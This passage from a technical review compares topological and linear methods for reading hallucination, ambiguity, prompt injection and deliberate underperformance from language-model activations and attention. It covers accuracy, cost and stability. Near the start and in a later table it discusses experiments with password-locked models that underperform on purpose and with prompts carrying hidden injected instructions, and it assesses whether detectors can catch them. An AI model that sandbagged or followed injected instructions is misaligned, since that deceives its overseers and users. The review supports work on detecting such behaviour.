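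Barcodes again separated the two conditions, with perfect accuracy in Mistral. The classifier identifies only the condition, so it could show that a model was underperforming but not what the correct answer was. The password is also part of the prompt, so the barcodes may reflect its presence rather than any concealment. Running the original models on the same prompts, with and without the password, would show how much of the difference comes from the password.

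The study gives no linear baseline for this experiment. It also used at most 3,347 questions, too few to fill a batch with 4,096 different activations, so the batches must have been smaller or contained repeats.

The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. At the last layer of Mistral, loops appeared at a scale 14.7 units larger for poisoned prompts than for clean ones. In the password experiment, they appeared at a scale 14.6 units larger when the model answered correctly than when it underperformed. A detector trained on the injection experiment to treat loops at larger scales as a warning sign would therefore flag the model that answered correctly. In Llama, loops appeared at larger scales in the underperforming condition at all five layers. Barcodes can distinguish the conditions in each experiment, but there is no common sign of deception.

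### How closely does an answer attach to its source?

Other methods assess one answer at a time, mostly to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims in a model's output. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduced TOHA, a detector designed for models that answer from a text in the prompt, such as a retrieved document.

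TOHA starts with the attention graph of a single head, where a weight of w between two tokens becomes a distance of 1 − w. It then:

1. sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, which merges the prompt into one group;
2. adds up the lengths of the component bars, which gives the length of the shortest set of links that attaches every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens;
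3. divides this length by the number of answer tokens;
4. averages the result over at most ten heads, chosen because they best separate a small set of labelled examples.

For example, suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.8 to a prompt token. The second gives 0.6 to the first answer token and 0.3 to a prompt token. The distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, so the shortest links have a total length of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, or 0.3 per token. If the first token gave the prompt token a weight of 0.2 instead, the distances would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and the total would be 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, or 0.55 per token. Higher scores suggest that the answer is less firmly tied to the prompt.

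Bazarova and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 labelled examples per model to choose attention heads. They also trained a linear probe on 100 examples for one of the models, LLaMA-2-13B. The table shows the AUROC for that model, including a baseline that uses the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token.

| Dataset | Task | TOHA | Linear probe | Entropy |
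|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MS MARCO | Questions with longer answers | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CNN/DM and recent news | Longer news summaries | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

TOHA's advantage on CoQA is large. The comparison is fair for someone who has only 100 labels, but it doesn't show that the activations fail to encode the information linearly, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit 100 examples. CoQA and SQuAD had several hundred more labelled answers for this model, so the researchers could have checked whether the gap shrinks when the probe is trained on more of them.

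The labels for these two datasets may also favour TOHA. An answer counted as supported if it exactly matched the reference answer. If it had little overlap with the reference and didn't contain it, it was a candidate hallucination, which GPT-4o then confirmed or rejected. The reference answers in SQuAD are phrases from the passage, so many supported answers copy the source text. The heads that TOHA selects are often copying heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current text. When Bazarova and colleagues used the four strongest copying heads, without hallucination labels, the AUROC on CoQA was 0.89 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

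The simplest topological summary, the length of the attention graph's whole minimum spanning tree, did much worse. The score becomes this length if the distances between prompt tokens stay in the graph. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.75 on CoQA and below 0.4 on MS MARCO. So most of the benefit comes from measuring how the answer attaches to the prompt rather than the overall shape of the attention graph.

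An even simpler score might do as well. It is 1 minus the highest attention weight that an answer token gives to any earlier token, averaged over all answer tokens. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most also connects the whole answer to the prompt, so this score can never be lower than TOHA's for the same head. In the first example above, the two are equal. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA beat several other attention measures, such as entropy and the share of attention on the first token. They don't report a comparison with this simpler score, which would show whether the spanning forest is needed.

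In a transfer test on Mistral-7B, heads were chosen on one dataset and used to score answers from another. On the two sets of news summaries, the source of the labelled examples made no statistically significant difference to the scores. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the scores were only 0.60 and 0.66 to begin with and varied considerably between runs. More convincingly, the same four heads separated the classes well on three datasets.

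TOHA can help check whether a model has stuck to a document, but its score is weak evidence of what the model believes. The score will be low if the model copies an error from the document, even if the model has learned the correct fact. It may be high when the model correctly adds a fact from memory.

### Loops in attention from layer to layer

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) use zigzag persistence in *HalluZig* to track how attention graphs change across all of a model's layers. They average the attention weights of all heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10%, and record the layers at which each loop of tokens appears and disappears as a barcode. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses a summary of the barcode to predict whether the text contains a hallucination. They expect a model's attention to be more stable when it gives a factual answer.

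The main results are the best of several runs with different random seeds, so they look better than a typical run. The table gives the AUROC for the best version overall, which turns each barcode into a small heat map. The baselines are simpler statistics of the attention weights.

| Dataset | Model | Best run | Average of five runs | Best attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
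| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.717 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |

On average, the method did better than the baselines on TruthfulQA and on FAVA, a set of human-labeled passages. It did worse on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. On news summaries, it scored 0.73 to 0.74, while the baseline scored 0.54 to 0.60. Samaga and colleagues don't compare it with a linear probe on activations.

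Text length is a serious concern because the number of loops can grow much faster than the number of tokens. The number of independent loops in a connected graph is the number of links minus the number of tokens plus one. If the graph keeps 10% of all possible links, a text of 100 tokens has 495 links and 396 loops. A text of 200 tokens has 1,990 links and 1,791 loops, which is about 4.5 times as many loops.

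Length is probably also related to the labels. A summary counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported phrase, which is more likely in a longer text. For the question datasets, GPT-4o-mini labelled answers as hallucinations if they introduced facts that weren't in the reference answer, so an answer with extra correct facts could also receive that label. The study doesn't include a baseline that uses only the number of tokens, which would show how much of the score length can explain.

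An AUROC of 0.7 may not require any topology, because simple signals can be fairly strong on this kind of task. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested models from four families on questions that included real facts, plausible fabrications and things nobody could know. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.63, and the entropy of the model's token predictions reached 0.757. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which means they tended to be more confident when wrong. These scores aren't directly comparable with HalluZig's because the questions differ.

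The TruthfulQA results are also uncertain because the classes are very unequal in size. One label covered 711 of the 817 answers, and the next most common covered only 91. With a fifth of the data used for testing, the test set would have about 18 answers from the smaller class. This may be why the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs.

There is some evidence that changes between layers matter. A version that computed a separate barcode for each layer had an F1 score about 13 points lower. Using only the first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the F1 score from using all of them.

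Samaga and colleagues tested transfer between models but not between datasets. They trained a classifier on FAVA with Vicuna-7B, tested it with Llama-3-8B, and then did the reverse. The classifier beat the attention baseline by 3% and 7%. The passages for both models came from the same collection, so the classifier could have transferred by relying on properties of the text, including its length.

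### Ambiguous questions

*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a question is ill-posed before the model has written anything. An ill-posed question has no valid answer or several plausible ones. For example, "Who won the World Cup?" doesn't give a year or a sport. The method takes the activations of the question's tokens at one layer, reduces their dimensions, and treats them as a point cloud. It summarises the cloud's barcode with seven numbers, three for components and four for loops, and a logistic regression uses these to make the prediction.

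They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average macro-F1 score, which gives each class equal weight.

| Task | Seven barcode statistics | Probe on seven neurons | Best prompting method on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA: clear or ambiguous | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.1 |
| CLAMBER: clear or one of eight problems | 39.4 | 36.6 | 35.8 |

The probe uses only seven coordinates of the activation, so that both methods have the same number of inputs. This disadvantages the probe, which would normally use thousands of coordinates, while the seven barcode statistics depend on every token in the question. Even so, the probe scored higher than the barcode statistics on three of the eight models on AmbigQA. On Ministral-3-14B, it scored 83.6 and the barcode statistics scored 78.0. An ordinary linear probe might well score higher still.

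The barcode statistics scored between 78.0 and 79.3 on AmbigQA for every model, despite large differences in size and design. The models may all represent ambiguity in a similar way, but the scores would also be similar if the statistics reflected the text of the question, which is the same for every model. One statistic is the share of the total component length in the five longest bars. If all the bars had the same length, this share would be 5/9 for a question of ten tokens and 5/19 for one of 20 tokens. The classifier can therefore estimate the length of the question, and ambiguous questions may be shorter because they leave out details such as a date.

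Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of the seven statistics can separate clear from ill-posed questions. The theorem assumes that the tokens of an ill-posed question form either separate groups or a ring, and that the tokens of a clear question form neither. The main doubt is whether real activations meet this condition.

They then used the barcodes to help models respond to ambiguous questions. For each new question, the method finds training questions with similar barcodes. It takes the model's average activation on those it handled well, subtracts its average activation on those it answered without noticing the ambiguity, and adds the difference to the model's activations on the new question. The model then gave an acceptable response, such as a request for clarification, to 51% of the questions it had previously handled badly. An alternative method based on seven neurons reached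 27%.

This is a practical success, but it doesn't show that topology was responsible. The vector that changes the model's behaviour is an ordinary difference of means, and the barcodes only select the examples. The topological method could also alter every coordinate, compared with only seven for the alternative. A fairer comparison would keep the full vector and choose the examples at random or by the similarity of their activations.

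### How close do these results come to a belief?

These experiments have five different targets, and few of them include a strong linear baseline or a test on other data.

| Study | Target | Judged at once | Linear baseline | Transfer to other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay and colleagues, injection | An instruction hidden in the prompt | A batch of prompts | Yes, nearly perfect on single prompts | New attacks, but no classification score |
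| Fay and colleagues, password | Deliberate underperformance | A batch of prompts | No | No |
| Bazarova and colleagues | An answer without support in the prompt | One answer | Yes, on one model with 100 examples | Yes, on one model |
| Samaga and colleagues | A text that people or a language model labelled as hallucinated | One text | No | No, only between models |
| Jiang and colleagues | An ill-posed question | One question | Only on seven neurons | No score in the main results |

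None of these targets is a belief of the model's. The password experiment comes closest, because the models could answer the questions before the researchers trained them to fail. The TruthfulQA results concern false answers, but they don't distinguish a misconception the model believes from one it merely repeats. Hidden instructions, missing support and ambiguity are properties of the text the model reads or writes, so a detector could find them without access to the model's beliefs.

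Mallen and colleagues' quirky models would allow a direct test. The model would read each question twice, once with each possible answer, and the researchers would compute a barcode from the activations of all the tokens. They would train a classifier on the barcodes from Alice's prompts and test it on those from Bob's, using only questions where the two disagree. As with the linear probes, an AUROC near 1 would mean the barcodes track the truth and not the model's output. The two versions of a question differ only in the answer, so length and subject would confound the results much less than in the experiments above.

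This test should include a linear probe on the same tokens, because the barcode might contain information that the probe already captures. If adding the barcode statistics to the probe's score improved the results on Bob's prompts, the barcode would contain information about the truth that the linear probe had missed.

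## What do the methods cost, and how stable are their results?

Most probes need very little computation compared with running the model itself. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 multiplications, one per coordinate. A language model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications per token, about two million times as many. Computation becomes an obstacle only for methods that compare many activations with each other. For the other methods, labels and settings matter far more than the amount of computation.

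### Scoring one input

On Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, the number of weights in the neural network that Bhandari and colleagues trained, with its layers of 256, 64 and 32 units, is

2,304 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 = 608,288

leaving out the constant that each unit adds. The network uses each weight once per score, so it does 264 times as much work as a linear probe on the same activation. That is still less than a thousandth of what Gemma does to process one token.

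Some nonlinear methods need more computation. A kernel probe that stores 5,000 training examples with 4,096 coordinates each needs about 20 million multiplications. The LSTM that Damirchi and colleagues trained uses all its 4.76 million weights at every step between layers. For a text of 50 tokens, it needs roughly 7.6 billion multiplications, about 2% of what Llama-3.1-8B needs to process the same text.

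The methods differ more in the compute they need for training than for scoring. Lee, Seo and Lim took about 30 seconds on one GPU to test a linear probe at every layer with 5,000 examples, and another five seconds to train the final probes at the five best layers. These times don't include running the model to get the activations. Bhandari and colleagues tuned their network separately at each layer, choosing among four learning rates and four batch sizes, with up to 50 passes through the training data per attempt.

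### Billions of triangles

Finding loops with persistent homology requires checking triangles as well as pairs of points, and the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of points.

| Points | Pairs | Possible triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion |

At eight bytes each, 11.4 billion triangles would fill about 92 gigabytes, too much for the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Fay and colleagues used. Their software, Ripser++, needed only about 2.1 gigabytes per barcode because it generates triangles from the distances as it needs them instead of storing them all. The calculation can also stop early, once the scale is large enough to connect one point to all the others, because by then every loop has filled in and no new one can form.

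Each barcode took about 37 seconds to compute. With eight running at once on four GPUs, the 128 barcodes for one layer took about ten minutes, five layers of one model took 50 minutes, and all six models took five hours. Each batch contains 4,096 prompts, so 37 seconds works out to only nine milliseconds per prompt, but the result applies only to the batch as a whole.

Smaller batches would have needed much less computation. Batches of 100 prompts, which were enough in the later layers of Mistral 7B, have about 70,000 times fewer possible triangles than batches of 4,096. Fay and colleagues also measured the distance between the clean and poisoned barcode summaries, relative to the variation within each group. This ratio rose with batch size but was nearly the same for 1,000 and 1,500 points, so 4,096 was probably more than they needed.

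The average death of components doesn't require any triangles, because the minimum spanning tree is enough to calculate it.

TOHA, the detector that measures how closely an answer attaches to its prompt, takes little compute. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 100, one attention head has 50,000 links between prompt and answer and 4,950 within the answer. Ten heads have about 550,000 links, so the work is similar in scale to running the small neural network. Obtaining the attention weights may be the more demanding step, since fast implementations of attention avoid storing them.

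SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with extra answers from the same model. Bazarova and colleagues found TOHA about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT with one extra answer, and they estimate that it is more than 70 times faster than SelfCheckGPT with the usual 10 to 20. With 20 extra answers, SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUROC in seven of 21 combinations of model and dataset, TOHA had the higher AUROC in 13, and they tied in one. SelfCheckGPT's largest lead was on conversational questions with LLaMA-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.95 and TOHA scored 0.84.

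### How many labels does each method need?

Cho and colleagues report that with 25 labelled examples, their method based on two class averages recovers 90% of its full-data AUROC on GPT-2. The method scored 0.60 with five labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. The 90% figure overstates how well the method works with 25 labels, because guessing already scores 0.5. With 25 labels, the method recovers about 70% of its full-data improvement over guessing.

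Simpler probes tend to do better with few labels. Lee, Seo and Lim found that reducing the activations to three directions before training a classifier helped with 200 examples or fewer, but logistic regression on the full activation did better with 500 or more. On Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues found almost no difference between class averages and logistic regression with up to 100 labels. With 400 labels, class averages scored 0.907 and logistic regression scored 0.894.

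TOHA uses labels only to choose attention heads, and its scores changed little when Bazarova and colleagues cut the number of labels from 100 to 50. It can also work without labels by using the four heads that copy text most strongly. On questions with longer answers, this lowered the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.62 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.76 to 0.66 for Mistral-7B.

At the other extreme, Bhandari and colleagues used at least 643,000 training examples per model. Automatic grading made the answers easy to label, but each model first had to generate 640,000 of them, which takes far more computation than scoring them with any of these probes.

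Computing a persistent homology barcode or a local intrinsic dimension requires no labels, but using either as a detector requires some, to learn which values go with false answers. For barcodes, that relationship can reverse from one layer to the next.

### The choice of layer and penalty

Linear probes take little compute to run, but their results are fairly sensitive to the layer they read. Lee, Seo and Lim compared several rules for choosing the layer. The table shows the average AUROC over three models and three datasets.

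| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through the model | 0.910 |
| Random | 0.918 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Average of the probes at all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of the probes at the five best layers in training | 0.954 |

The differences are larger on TruthfulQA, where the layer a quarter of the way through the model scored 0.855 and the best one 0.940. Averaging five layers removes the need to find the best one, but it takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 4,096. Lee, Seo and Lim estimate that averaging produces 15% to 20% fewer false alarms than always using the middle layer, when both detectors catch 90% of the wrong answers.

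A middle layer is not a safe choice for every model. Cho and colleagues found that the best layer was the last one in all three GPT-2 models, but between 46% and 75% of the way through in the eight larger models.

The strength of the penalty on large weights matters about as much as the choice of layer, and it can reverse the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes. On the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, a linear probe at the best layer scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one. A neural network on the same activations scored 0.950. A researcher who kept the weak penalty, a common default, would conclude that a nonlinear probe helps, even though the linear probe is slightly better with the strong penalty.

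A probe's classifications can be stable even if its weights vary with the training data. Lee, Seo and Lim ranked activation coordinates by their importance to a linear probe, repeating the ranking on five overlapping parts of the training data. Only four coordinates were in the top 20 every time. Many coordinates carry similar information, so replacing one with another has little effect on the probe's score. A high ranking is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores truth.

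### Tokens and random seeds

Bhandari and colleagues took the probes they had trained at the appended "True" or "False" and tested them at the last token of the answer, with no appended word. On Gemma, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for logistic regression and 0.59 for discriminant analysis. On Llama, the network was no longer significantly better than chance, while discriminant analysis and difference of means scored about 0.56. No probe worked on Qwen. Neither the neural network nor the linear probes were consistently more robust to the change of token.

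Neural networks also start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can give different results. Bhandari and colleagues averaged three runs for their main probes on Gemma, but ran each network on Llama and Qwen only once. Chance differences between runs could account for some of the narrowest leads. Logistic regression and difference of means give the same answer each time.

The results of all the methods depend on which questions end up in the test set. For the linear probes of Cho and colleagues, the standard deviation of the scores across five splits of the questions was between 0.01 and 0.04, larger than many of the reported gaps between linear and nonlinear classifiers. A smaller gap can still be real, because the scores of two classifiers evaluated on the same splits tend to go up or down together, but only a split-by-split comparison would show it. TOHA's scores on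 Mistral-7B varied by 0.01 on conversational questions and by 0.09 on long news summaries.

### Settings for measures of shape

The stability theorem guarantees that small movements of the points change a barcode only slightly, but it does not cover the choice of layer, distance or neighbourhood. In the password experiment by Fay and colleagues, a low average death of components indicated deliberate underperformance at four layers of Mistral 7B but correct answers at the first one. A classifier trained separately at each layer can learn either rule, but anyone using the statistic directly as a sign of deception would first have to know which rule applies.

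The results also depend on which distance is used. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, poisoned prompts were more spread out than clean ones by straight-line distance. Fay and colleagues also measured cosine distances, which depend only on direction, between the changes that the retrieved texts caused in the activations. In the middle layers of the same model, these cosine distances were smaller for poisoned prompts. The two measurements use different vectors, so the choice of distance may not be the only reason the results differ.

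Fay and colleagues used 30 neighbours to measure how evenly nearby activations spread out because, of the numbers they tried, 30 gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts. Choosing a setting this way exaggerates the difference unless it is confirmed on a separate set of prompts. They did check that two random halves of the clean prompts gave nearly the same value, which rules out a large effect from sampling noise alone. For the neuron clouds, which plot each coordinate's value at one layer against its value at another, the result depended on the distance between the layers. Clean and poisoned prompts differed clearly when the layers were one or three apart, but at a distance of ten the result largely overlapped with that for randomly shuffled neurons.

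Methods that keep only the strongest attention links need a threshold. HalluZig keeps the top 10%, which left 396 loops in the earlier example of a text with 100 tokens. Keeping 5% would leave about 150 loops, and 20% would leave 891. A classifier trained at one threshold would receive very different barcodes at another, even if the model's attention were the same.

### What counts as true

A linear boundary also moves when researchers change the definition of truth. In the earlier example, true statements lie at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1), and statements about invented things at (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe for true against false has weights (2, 0). If researchers count invented statements as "not true" and include as many of them as false ones, the average of the "not true" class becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The weights then become (1.5, 0.5), which turns the boundary by about 18 degrees.

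With the threshold halfway between the class averages, a statement at (0.1, 1) lies on the true side of the first boundary and the false side of the second, even though its activation is the same in both cases. The model represents this statement as only slightly more likely true than false. A neural network could bend its boundary around the invented statements and keep the original classification, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

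Automatic grading similarly changes the definition. If the grader marks requests for clarification as wrong, as it did for Bhandari and colleagues, a probe trained on many such labels may learn to detect whether the model gave an answer at all.

### The methods side by side

The costs below leave out running the language model itself.

| Method | Cost of one score | Labels | Main source of instability | Transfer |
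|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | About 4,096 multiplications | 25 for a rough probe, 500 or more for a good one | Training data, layer and penalty | Cho and colleagues: average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 after training on one dataset, and 0.73 to 0.91 after training on several, for models with at least a billion parameters |
| Neural network on one layer | About 0.6 to 1.1 million multiplications | More than 100,000 in the studies where it usually led | Tuning, token and random seed | Bhandari and colleagues: ahead of the best linear probe in five of six tests, by 0.01 to 0.09, and 0.10 behind in the sixth |
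| Local intrinsic dimension | About 8 million multiplications with 2,000 stored answers | None for the score itself | Number of neighbours, and whether people or the model wrote the answers | No direct test |
| LSTM on the steps between layers | About 7.6 billion multiplications for 50 tokens | A labelled set of questions | Choice of training set | Damirchi and colleagues: 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points ahead of a one-layer linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
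| Barcodes of activations from many prompts | About 37 seconds on a GPU per batch of 4,096 prompts | Batches from both conditions | Layer, distance and variety of the prompts | Fay and colleagues: fewer loops on new attacks too, but no classification score |
| TOHA | About 550,000 attention links for a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer | 50 to 100, or none | Dataset and choice of heads | Bazarova and colleagues: no significant loss on two sets of news summaries, where scores were only 0.60 and 0.66 to begin with |
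| HalluZig | Grows with the number of attention links and layers | A labelled set of texts | Attention threshold and text length | Samaga and colleagues: 3% and 7% ahead of an attention baseline on another model, with no test on another dataset |
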